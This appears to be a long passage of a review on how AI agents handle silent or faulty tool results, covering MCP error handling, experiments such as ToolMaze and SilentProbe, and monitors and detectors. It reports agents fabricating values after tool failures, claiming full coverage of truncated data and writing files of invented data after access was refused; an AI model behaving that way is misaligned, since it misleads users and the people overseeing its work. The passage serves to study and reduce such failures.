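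The client then decides what to show the model. Under the specification, clients "SHOULD" pass on tool execution errors and "MAY" pass on protocol errors. Neither is an absolute requirement, which would be marked "MUST". Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, one of the protocol's own guides, describes protocol errors as never reaching the model. A model can't correct a mistake in a tool's input if it never receives the error, so an accepted proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, moved these mistakes into results with isError set to true.

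Next, the harness converts the result into the model provider's format. Anthropic's format has an error flag, is_error, which the harness has to set. The software that runs the model then turns the whole conversation into one text, using a template specific to that model. From the model's side, the failure exists only as text in the conversation's history (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026, *Same Error, Different Recovery*).

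The flag can be missing for several reasons. The server may never set it, the harness may copy the text without it, or the template may have no wording for it. In October 2026 Woo and colleagues surveyed the documentation and code of several programs that run models or pass requests to them, and found none that rewrote or annotated failed tool results. The programs passed on whatever the client had sent, so it is safest for the tool's author to state the failure in the result's text as well. Model Context Protocol documentation for another library describes the text and other content of a result as what the model will see as the tool's output, and the flag is not part of that content.

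As a further safeguard, MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, a machine-readable description of the data it returns. The server must then return data that fit the schema, and the client should check them. In the specification's example, a weather tool must return temperature and humidity as numbers. The text "Service under maintenance" would fail this check, but a humidity of −9999 would pass because the example sets no limits on the number. The example also makes every field compulsory, so a programmer whose sensor has no humidity reading can either report an error and lose the temperature too, or fill the gap with a number. Some will probably fill the gap.

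### What arrives instead of the data

The results that reach an agent after a failure differ in how much evidence of the failure is left.

A plain error has both a flag and an explanation. Most web services send a three-digit HTTP status code ahead of the content. A 200 means success, 403 means access is forbidden, and 503 means the service is unavailable. The code is a more detailed flag than isError because it can suggest what to do next. Retrying may make sense after a 503, but it won't remove a 403. The code can also be wrong. When a caller sent too many requests, one company's service returned 400, the code for a malformed request, instead of 429, so a careful caller could have searched a valid request for mistakes.

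Some responses describe an error in their text but carry a flag that indicates success. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes services that return the code 200 with the text "Service under maintenance". A person would see the problem immediately, and a language model may well see it too, but a program that checks only the code will treat the response as a success.

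A placeholder or default value also leaves out the explanation of the failure. A missing price may arrive as 0, and a missing name as "N/A" or an empty field. Some placeholders are easy to recognise, but 0 can be a real value.

An empty or truncated result is harder still. An empty list may mean that there are no matching records, or that the service failed to interpret the query. A list of 1,000 records may be complete, or it may be the first tenth of 10,000. The result may contain nothing false, but the agent goes wrong if it assumes that the result is complete.

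Other classifications start from the component at fault. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 55 studies to list 36 kinds of exception in twelve parts of an agent system, with separate entries for faulty tool output, malformed responses and mismatches of meaning between programs. This list helps an engineer repair a known failure, but an agent in the middle of a task first needs to be able to tell that something failed.

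### Four calls to one service

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give an example of how little information an agent may have. They called a commercial service that finds people by seniority and employer size. The service uses "vp" for vice presidents and separates the ends of a range with a comma, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees.

| Seniority | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
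| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned the code 200 and no error. The zero looks like a finding that mid-sized companies have no vice presidents, but the service didn't recognize the term "vice_president". When the range contained a hyphen, the service ignored company size, so the count matched the one with no size given. If 28,417 is the right answer, about 82 per cent of the 160,884 people in that count work for companies of the wrong size. Li and colleagues consider the ignored filter more dangerous than the zero, since an empty result at least looks suspicious to a careful user.

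No single response reveals the problem, so they compared the responses to three calls. The first call omits the setting under test, the second gives it a valid value, and the third gives it a slightly wrong value of the sort a language model might write. If the wrong value produces the same result as no value, the service has ignored it. If the wrong value returns no records but the valid value returns some, the service has failed silently. If both values produce the same result, the service interpreted the wrong value correctly and there is no fault. They made the call without the setting twice because live databases can change between calls; one count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042.

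They scored 219 such variations on services from 27 companies. When the limits on a setting were in a form that software could check, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 faulty values produced an error. When the limits were stated only in a sentence of the description, 44 of 61 faulty values failed silently. The team also examined 2,501 public descriptions of web services and found that only 15.2 per cent of their 721,320 settings had any limit that software could check.

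The contrast between the two groups is less surprising given that all the calls went through Monid, an intermediary that checks each request against the published description and that produced 110 of the 111 errors. The experiment shows that a checker catches what its rules cover and that the companies' own services often let the rest through. It doesn't show that companies which publish stricter descriptions also run more careful services. The team, which discloses its affiliation with Monid, tested only services that cost at most two cents a call, so the 44 in 61 is a poor estimate for web services in general, though this caution doesn't apply to the four counts.

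Their comparison also misses one kind of failure. A car-listing service described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models requested used ones in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible listings of the wrong kind. The request was valid and the service answered it correctly, so only someone who knew the original task could have noticed the error.

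These errors reach users. In 41 per cent of the 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, the model's reply to the user was that no such records existed.

### The ToolUniverse audit

An agent usually reaches a web service through a wrapper, a small program that presents the service as a tool. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) tried to find where information is lost between the service and the agent. They used ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, and concentrated on biological databases.

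They began with a random sample of 63 databases and similar resources. An AI agent read the documentation, release notes and reported bugs for each, and listed places where the website, the web service and the wrapper seemed to disagree. It then turned each suspicion into a request, with real identifiers, for another agent to carry out. The request didn't mention the suspected fault, so the second agent had no reason to look for it. If the first attempt showed the fault, four more followed, with different inputs where possible; if it didn't, two more followed. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases on 15 of the resources by hand.

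The researchers confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the web service, which offered less than the website did, and 25 in the wrapper. The other 14 arose in the database, in the agent's interpretation, or at a point the researchers couldn't determine. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 cases.

Some of the missing information is scientifically important. AMPSphere, a database of peptides that may kill microbes, shows the estimated probability that each peptide does so on its website, but its web service leaves this out. The service for ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, indicates which laboratories' submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops this field. An agent can't tell from what it receives that either item is missing.

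In other cases the data arrived intact and the agent misread them. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, gives each site a score of −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q measures statistical significance. A score of 50 means Q is 0.00001. The agent described the score as a general level of confidence. This is the same kind of mistake as applying the wrong scale factor to a databus word, and a flag marking the data as valid could not have prevented it.

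Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their 91 failures in 198 tests don't mean that tools fail silently 46 per cent of the time, because every test started from a suspected fault. They say once that they chose the 15 resources at random and once that they chose resources with documented candidates for failure. The split between service, wrapper and agent also depends on which faults the first agent suspected, though that alone seems unlikely to explain why so many of them were upstream of the model.

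They also observe, without giving figures, that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

### When a script reads the result

In all these cases a language model reads the tool result and may detect that something is odd. But agents also write scripts that call a tool and process its output directly, so only what the script prints reaches the model. Of the ways an agent can mistake an error for data, this is the closest to what happened on Flight 501, because a script, like the OBC's flight program, applies one fixed interpretation to whatever it receives.

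Working this way helps because a long response takes up space in the conversation and can distract the model. One component of the toolkit that Wright and colleagues describe has the model write a short Python function to extract the answer from a response. On about 1,300 questions, this improved 15 models' results by an average of 16 per cent over letting them read the response themselves.

The following script adds up three invoices in euros, using exchange rates from a web service. The text after each # is a comment.

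```python
rates = response.get("rates", {})             # empty if there are no rates
total = 0
for invoice in invoices:
    rate = rates.get(invoice["currency"], 0)  # 0 if this rate is missing
    total = total + invoice["amount"] * rate
print(total)
```

Suppose that the service returns rates for the dollar and the pound but none for the Swiss franc. The rates below are invented.

| Invoice | Correct rate | Correct value in euros | Value in the script |
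|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 US dollars | 0.90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 5,000 pounds | 1.15 | 5,750 | 5,750 |
| 8,000 Swiss francs | 1.05 | 8,400 | 0 |
| Total | | 23,150 | 14,750 |

The script prints 14,750, which is 36 per cent too low, and gives the model no sign that a rate was missing. If the service had returned only an error message, every rate would have become 0, and so would the total. The partial failure is worse here because a total of 0 would be easier to notice.

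The 0 in the fourth line keeps the script from crashing, much as the protected conversions in the SRI stored the nearest value that fitted. If the programmer writes rates[invoice["currency"]] instead, Python raises an exception when it reaches the franc. The script stops, and the harness returns the error text to the model, which can look for the rate elsewhere. Stopping is the better choice here because a script can usually run again a minute later, whereas a shutdown was fatal for a rocket in flight.

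Whether a default rate of 0 goes unnoticed also depends on the arithmetic. Multiplying by 0 raises no error, but if the service quoted francs per euro, the script would have to divide by the rate, and the resulting exception would stop the program.

Python gives some protection that the OBC lacked, since it keeps text and numbers apart. Trying to convert "Service under maintenance" into a number raises an exception. But some operations accept both text and lists. The function len, for example, counts the records in a list or the characters in a text. If a service puts its maintenance message where the list of records normally goes, a script that uses len to count records will report 25, the number of characters in the message. This is nearly the same mistake the OBC made, except that the false value is a harmless-looking 25 rather than a large angle.

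The wrappers in ToolUniverse are scripts of this kind, although people usually write them in advance. The ClinVar wrapper read the service's full response and passed on a shorter one, so no model saw the field it left out.

A script can also run on figures that an agent made up after a failure. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks in which it had to fetch data from a service and write a result file. When the service refused access, the agent still wrote a file in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. The agent must have invented the contents, since it had never received the data. The refusal had reached the model as a plain error, but it did not appear in anything a later program would read. The file had the right name and location, so a script would open it like any other.

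## What agents do with faulty tool results: experiments from 2024 to 2026

Researchers usually test how a language model handles faulty tool results by causing the faults on purpose. They put a small program between the model and the tool to replace a correct result with an error message, a wrong value or only part of the data. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can tell whether the model noticed the fault, found a way round it or gave the user a false result.

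### The broken calculator

In an early test of this kind, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) generated 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave each one to five language models along with a calculator's output. In the broken version, the output had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign, and nothing in it indicated a fault. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

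| Model | Correct without a calculator (best prompt) | Correct with a working calculator | Correct with a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% |

The models often copied the false number and made up a justification for it. The table makes the damage look larger than it was, because it compares scores from different prompts. The models' best scores without a calculator came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and, in most cases, included worked examples, while the last column comes from a simpler prompt. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step in both conditions, its score fell from 80 per cent without a calculator to 46 per cent with the broken one. Adding worked examples eliminated the loss, raising its score with the broken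 calculator to 87 per cent. Command-R still fell from 63 to 11 per cent with the same help.

A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's step-by-step score from 46 to 81 per cent. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. GPT-3.5 judged 79 per cent of the outputs correctly, and GPT-4 92 per cent. So even GPT-3.5 could often recognise the kind of false result that it copied when asked to answer the sum.

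The models were more likely to reject a false output if many of its characters differed from the right answer, while the size of the numerical error mattered much less. A range check, by contrast, catches large errors regardless of the digits. All five models rejected far fewer false outputs when the right answer was above a million.

Newer models still make this mistake, though some do so rarely. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models run code to solve arithmetic problems, then changed every number in the code's output by between 1 and 100 per cent, sometimes also reversing its sign. On average, the models reported the false result 35.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 8.3 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 60.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano, although both could solve about 94 per cent of the problems without a tool. The models adopted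 the same false numbers much less often when the user supplied them, which suggests that they rely more on a program's output than on a user's word.

*When Tools Lie* (2026) reports a similar fall in accuracy on mathematics problems for two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet. Both solved every graded problem when the tool worked. When it returned plausible but false results, Haiku solved 72 per cent and Sonnet 81 per cent. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 30 runs, so the difference between the models may be due to chance.

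### Nine faults in a realistic system

The broken calculator could only return wrong numbers, but an agent's tools can also refuse access, time out or return half a file. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a test system with eight tools that handle files, run commands, query databases, make web requests and do calculations. The files and databases were real, so an agent that tried to read a file without permission received the operating system's own error message.

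The experiment used 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative way to reach it if one tool failed. Without faults, the minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50 per cent chance of clearing at each retry. The other six faults were permanent, so the agent had to find another source or report that it couldn't get the data.

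The four agents used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent attempted every task three times with each fault that applied to the task, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Another language model compared the agents' final answers with the known answers. An answer counted as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

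| Agent | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku recovered about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often across all runs. When Haiku failed to recover, it was slightly more likely to give a false answer than to report the failure.

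The fault mattered as well as the model.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
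| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run with truncated data, an agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows, without an error. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". It had correctly added the rows it received, but the full total was 48,750 dollars, so its answer was 34 per cent too low. The agent also falsely claimed to have covered all the rows, with no evidence that it had.

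The 38.3 per cent fabrication rate for truncated data is probably an underestimate. It counts 124 fabrications in 324 runs, but in 17 of the 324 the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row. The agent therefore received damaged data in 223 runs. If all 124 fabrications occurred in those runs, the rate was 56 per cent.

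Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. Their statistics support this only weakly. The type of fault explains 6.1 per cent of the variation in fabrication between runs, and the model explains 3.8 per cent. The tasks, chance and other factors account for the remaining variation, about 90 per cent.

### Changing only what the tool returns

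A follow-up test gives better evidence that the content of the tool result matters. Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point in 27 of the tasks and varied only what it returned.

| Returned content | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

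Agents fabricated less often and answered correctly more often after a clear refusal than with partial data, presumably because the refusal prompted them to look for another source. The rate of honest failures hardly changed. The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 per cent of runs with partial data and never after a refusal, while the smaller Llama fabricated in 37 per cent of runs with partial data and 33 per cent after a refusal.

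Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mistake "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data at first sight and builds its answer on them. In 91 per cent of the runs in which a tool returned truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. They also found that agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for agents that retried once or not at all. That comparison is less convincing because truncated data, the most misleading fault, do not look like a failure, so runs with truncated data usually end up in the low-retry group regardless of the agent.

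The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When the researchers removed this step, correct recovery stayed almost the same, at 45.5 per cent, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, and from 38 to 52 per cent when the data was truncated. So written reasoning didn't help the agents solve more tasks, but it made them admit failure more often. An agent that has to describe a result before using it has another chance to say that the result looks incomplete.

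### What the monitor could catch

Kaynar and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce fabrication. One was to instruct agents to say when data were unavailable and never to invent a value. This lowered fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall and from 15 to 6 per cent after a denied permission. With truncated data the rate was 40 per cent, slightly higher than without the instruction. An agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

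The other was a monitor, which combined a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error had appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed each further step and could send the agent advice, for example to stop repeating a call that would never succeed. It then checked the final answer as follows:

1. If the answer was a sum, count or average, the code recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved and rejected it if the results differed.
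2. The code searched the tool results for the main figures in other answers and rejected an answer if none of them appeared.
3. If an answer contained nothing to check, the code asked the agent to restate it.
4. In the remaining cases, the language model checked whether the answer addressed the original question.

The agent could revise a rejected answer once. In an earlier version, the language model judged whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Looking for figures in the tool results is more reliable because the monitor can do it without having the right answer.

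With the full monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. The smaller Llama's correct answers rose from 19 to 39 per cent. Haiku fabricated less but also gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers. Since the monitor's model was stronger than any of the agents, some of the improvement may have come from its advice rather than its checks. With a version that used only code to check final answers, correct recovery was 54.7 per cent and fabrication was 13.4 per cent.

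The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. In 224 of the 324 runs it never acted, because no error appeared. Its checks would also have passed the total of 32,000, since the retrieved rows added up to that figure. To reject the total, the monitor would have needed independent information about the expected number of rows.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

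An agent that gives a wrong final answer may have missed the fault, or it may have noticed the fault and found no way round it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured these two failures separately in a benchmark that Woo and colleagues call Loud/Quiet. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated systems for things like travel booking, share trading and file storage. In each faulted run, one tool call failed once. The "loud" faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input setting, which all produced an error message. In the "quiet" fault, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20 to 60 per cent off or a list with one item missing.

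Another model then read what the agent wrote after the faulty result and judged whether the agent had treated it as a problem. By this measure, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an error message and 58.8 per cent of runs with a plausible wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs where the tool worked correctly.

Some of the apparent detections must therefore be false alarms. If agents raise them equally often whether or not there is a fault, and d is the share of faults they really detect, then

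reported problems = d + (1 − d) × 0.268.

This gives a d of about 88 per cent for explicit errors and 44 per cent for wrong values. These estimates are rough, and they count a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

Agents that noticed more faults did not clearly recover more often. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a run without faults. Even two fault-free runs with the same model agreed only 63.3 per cent of the time, because the models don't always act the same way. The figure was 60.4 per cent after a wrong value and 39.9 per cent when a tool was missing, the only fault that clearly lowered it. However, this measure misses one of the main dangers of wrong values, because an agent can read a false balance and report it to the user while the system's state stays correct.

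Kraishan also compared three pairs of related models, each including a "reasoning" model that deliberates at length before it answers. The reasoning models reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action more often. This does not necessarily contradict the Carnegie Mellon result that written reasoning reduces fabrication, because Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared different models and judged them by what they said. A reasoning model might detect a problem while deliberating and not mention it afterwards. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted plausible false results less often with all three tools. On balance, reasoning probably helps, but it is not a reliable protection.

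*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that puts more weight on recovery. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once normally and once with each of four faults, which are either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so the agent can recover by repeating it. After a permanent fault, the agent has to use other tools or, if there are none, stop and explain why.

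The table shows how often two of the nine models completed the tasks. The researchers ran the faulted tasks both with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and suggested how to handle them.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
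| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Across all nine models, the warned agents recovered from explicit faults 37 percentage points more often than from silent ones. For temporary faults, where a retry would have worked, the difference was 54 points.

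Zhu and colleagues designed the silent faults to be obvious without outside information. A tool might return a negative number of items, a percentage of 150, or a total of ten records with only two in the list. Both prompts also included a rule against replacing a tool result with the agent's own knowledge. The rule discourages agents from making up results, but it may also have made them more willing to accept absurd ones.

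### Tests on stronger models

Several of these agents ran on small or old models. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models handle faults better. Among the six ToolMaze models whose size is public, a tenfold increase in size went with a success rate 18 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a rate of recovery from faults only 5 points higher. Six models are too few to establish a trend.

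Yang and colleagues also tested web search, rewriting the search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For example, they changed results to name Olaf Scholz, the former German chancellor, as the current one. Their 14 main models adopted such answers 68 per cent of the time. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each did so about half the time.

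This is sometimes reasonable, because a search can be more reliable than a model's memory on questions such as who holds an office today. But the four stronger models adopted the false answer on 33 to 40 per cent of the questions that they had answered correctly without searching. Some of the main 14 models also switched to false answers about facts that can't change. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading the altered results. In some cases, a model questioned the search result and gave the right answer in its written reasoning, but still gave the user the false one.

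Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The models had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions. In the faulted runs, the catalogue service silently mishandled the request, for example by ignoring one condition, and returned a wrong count. Luna reported a wrong count in 59.0 per cent of these runs, Terra in 62.3 per cent and Sol in 89.4 per cent. When the service worked, Sol was the most accurate of the three, at 98.6 per cent.

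These counts contained no sign of the fault, unlike the absurd values in ToolMaze. The models could have detected it only with extra queries, such as changing a condition to see whether the count changed. So the experiment shows that they seldom made such checks unprompted, not that they missed a warning. The fault is realistic, since Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services, including one that made a count 691 times too large.

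Retrying isn't enough in such cases. When Li and colleagues tested commercial services, 94 of 192 runs ended with an empty result. The models tried a different search term in 11 of those runs but never found records, because they guessed synonyms such as "security" and "infosec" instead of the term the service required. Most of the models' replies expressed some caution, but one model sometimes answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers worked at American companies, without telling the user that the figure hadn't come from the service.

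In other cases, the agent cannot tell from the tool's output that data is missing. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent in commercial use whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. When 4,772 documents matched a request, the output still began with "Found 20 document(s)". The agent reviewed those 20 and moved on. A stronger model would have received the same misleading output, and a second model checking the answer against that output would have found no discrepancy.

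### When an error still passes for data

AI agents usually recognise an explicit error message, so they trust incomplete or slightly wrong data more often than they read a failure report as a measurement, the mistake made on Flight 501 in 1996. They still make that mistake when a tool labels a failed result as a success.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on tasks where it had to look up a value such as a bank balance but every tool call returned something unusable. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not having the value.

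| What the tool returned | Status label | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or expired value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the required field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that broke off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

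Some dishonest answers contain an invented value. Others repeat the unusable text as if it were the value, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", and these are closest to what the OBC did. The published rates combine the two kinds, so repeated text accounts for only part of the 45.3 and 23.3 per cent. The label does not fully explain the zero in the first row, because the server errors and timeouts also contained nothing that looked like a value.

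Truncation was the least harmful silent fault in this study but the most harmful one in the Carnegie Mellon study. The results differed because Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas the agent that reported 32,000 dollars still had enough rows to calculate a total.

Yang and colleagues tested another case close to that of Flight 501. When they replaced the right answer in the search results with an unrelated one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models still adopted it 12.6 per cent of the time. ToolMaze also includes tool results in which internal error text, such as the name of a program exception, has leaked into the data. Its main figures combine these with the other silent faults, so they don't show how often models mistake such text for data.

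Even a clearly labelled error can lead to a false answer, though usually not because the agent reads the error as data. When denied permission, the Carnegie Mellon agents fabricated in 15.3 per cent of runs. They can hardly have mistaken the refusal for a figure, so they must have taken their answers from elsewhere or made them up. Agents can also understand that a call has failed and still respond wrongly. Woo and colleagues found that after a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases, although retrying was the right response.

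An error message can contain bad advice. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines messages whose suggested next steps are correct for a human developer but not for an agent. As the title states, the harm is greatest for the most capable agents, perhaps because they follow instructions better.

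## Measures tested in agents and what they achieved

Error messages mislead agents partly because most tools put everything about a failure into one piece of text. A developer, a language model and the harness all have to work from that text, but the harness can't reliably interpret prose.

### Errors that a program can read

In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) measured how much ordinary software can determine from a failed call. Mehan drew 54 projects at random from the public registry of MCP servers, got responses from ten working servers and caused 21 harmless failures, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending arguments of the wrong type. The table compares what a program could determine from typed fields, such as isError, with what it could determine if it also understood the text.

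| What the result reveals | Typed fields only | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| The general response, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, setting or login to fix | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when repeating the call is safe | 0 | 0 |

The three failures that the typed fields missed looked like successes. The eight failures in the second row all had the same code. The servers used that code for both unknown tools and invalid arguments, so it didn't identify the cause.

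Mehan proposes putting the cause of an error, the permitted response and whether a retry is safe in separate fields for the harness, and leaving the explanation in the text for models and people. The harness would have to act on these fields itself, because a cause code alone doesn't seem to help a model much. When Mehan added one, the small model Llama 3.2 chose the preferred response in 39 of 105 decisions, compared with 42 without it.

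Mehan judged all the results alone and caused no timeouts or half-finished actions, the cases where advice on repeating a call matters most. But the zeros for typed fields don't depend on the sample, because the MCP standard has no fields for why a tool failed or whether it is safe to repeat the call. Even with such fields, a tool could report only the failures it detects.

### Detectors and attached warnings

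A detector between the tool and the model can look for failures that the tool didn't report. Wright and colleagues describe a toolkit, ALTK, with a component called Silent Error Review. This component uses a language model to read the user's request and the tool's response, and to classify the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. The harness can pass this verdict to the agent. On a benchmark of database queries, the component nearly doubled one measure of success, and agents needed fewer steps. A reviewer like this can recognise "Service under maintenance" in a response marked as successful, but it has little evidence for detecting a wrong number that looks plausible.

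In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used rules instead of a second model. Their program examined 400 fault-free runs and recorded regularities in what each tool returned, such as that a price was always positive or that the customer number in a response always matched the one in the request. If a later result broke a rule, the program left it in place and attached a warning that named the broken rule and listed other tools the agent could try.

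Four models each ran 80 ToolMaze workflows with silent faults. Warnings that listed alternative tools raised the share of completed runs from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent. They fixed 62 failing runs but broke 7 successful ones, and 230 of the 320 runs failed even with the warnings. The list of tools seems to have produced the gain. In a separate test, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

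The rules caught 79.6 per cent of the silent faults and raised a false alarm on 1.39 per cent of correct results. When faults are rare, even that false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. If 100 of 10,000 tool results were faulty, the rules would flag about 80 of them, along with about 138 of the 9,900 correct results. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, false alarms rescued five runs and spoiled five.

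The detector also did worse on faults its designers hadn't planned for. When someone who hadn't seen the rules wrote faults based on real incidents, the detector caught only about 46 per cent of them. On one of the two models tested, it found 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

When a tool reports an error, the harness normally leaves it in the tool result. Woo and colleagues tested whether a model responds better when the same error appears elsewhere. They also added a sentence of guidance, for example that the failure was temporary and the call was worth repeating.

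One version deleted the failed call and described it in the user's earlier message. This helped most models retry or correct a call, but two Llama models kept calling tools when they should have stopped. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95 per cent of cases with the original conversation and in 2 per cent with the rewritten one. When the researchers kept the failed call and added the description as a new user message, the model stopped every time.

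They built this second version into the software that runs the model. It detects failures from flags and standard error texts, then adds the note. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3 to 43 per cent.

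Because the software had to infer the kind of each error from the error's wording, it gave the right guidance for only 29.8 per cent of ToolMaze's errors. It gave the wrong guidance for 3.9 per cent and none for the rest. A harness that was given the exact kind of each fault did 16.8 points better with one group of models and 18.5 points better with the other. This supports Mehan's case for a cause field, although the two systems also differed in where they put the guidance.

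Scores on Loud/Quiet did not measurably improve, changing by −1.1 and +0.5 points. That benchmark scores a run on its final state, which one better decision may not change, and the software gave no guidance about missing tools.

The clearest improvement came in the small test with a coding agent that was refused access to its data. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file of invented data. Without it, one model reported the problem in four of its six runs and another in three of six.

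### Checking a count with more queries

These measures do little about a count that is correctly formatted but wrong. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard to detect such errors. It is a harness that tests a result by sending further queries to the same service. The Carnegie Mellon monitor checked answers only against data the agent had already retrieved.

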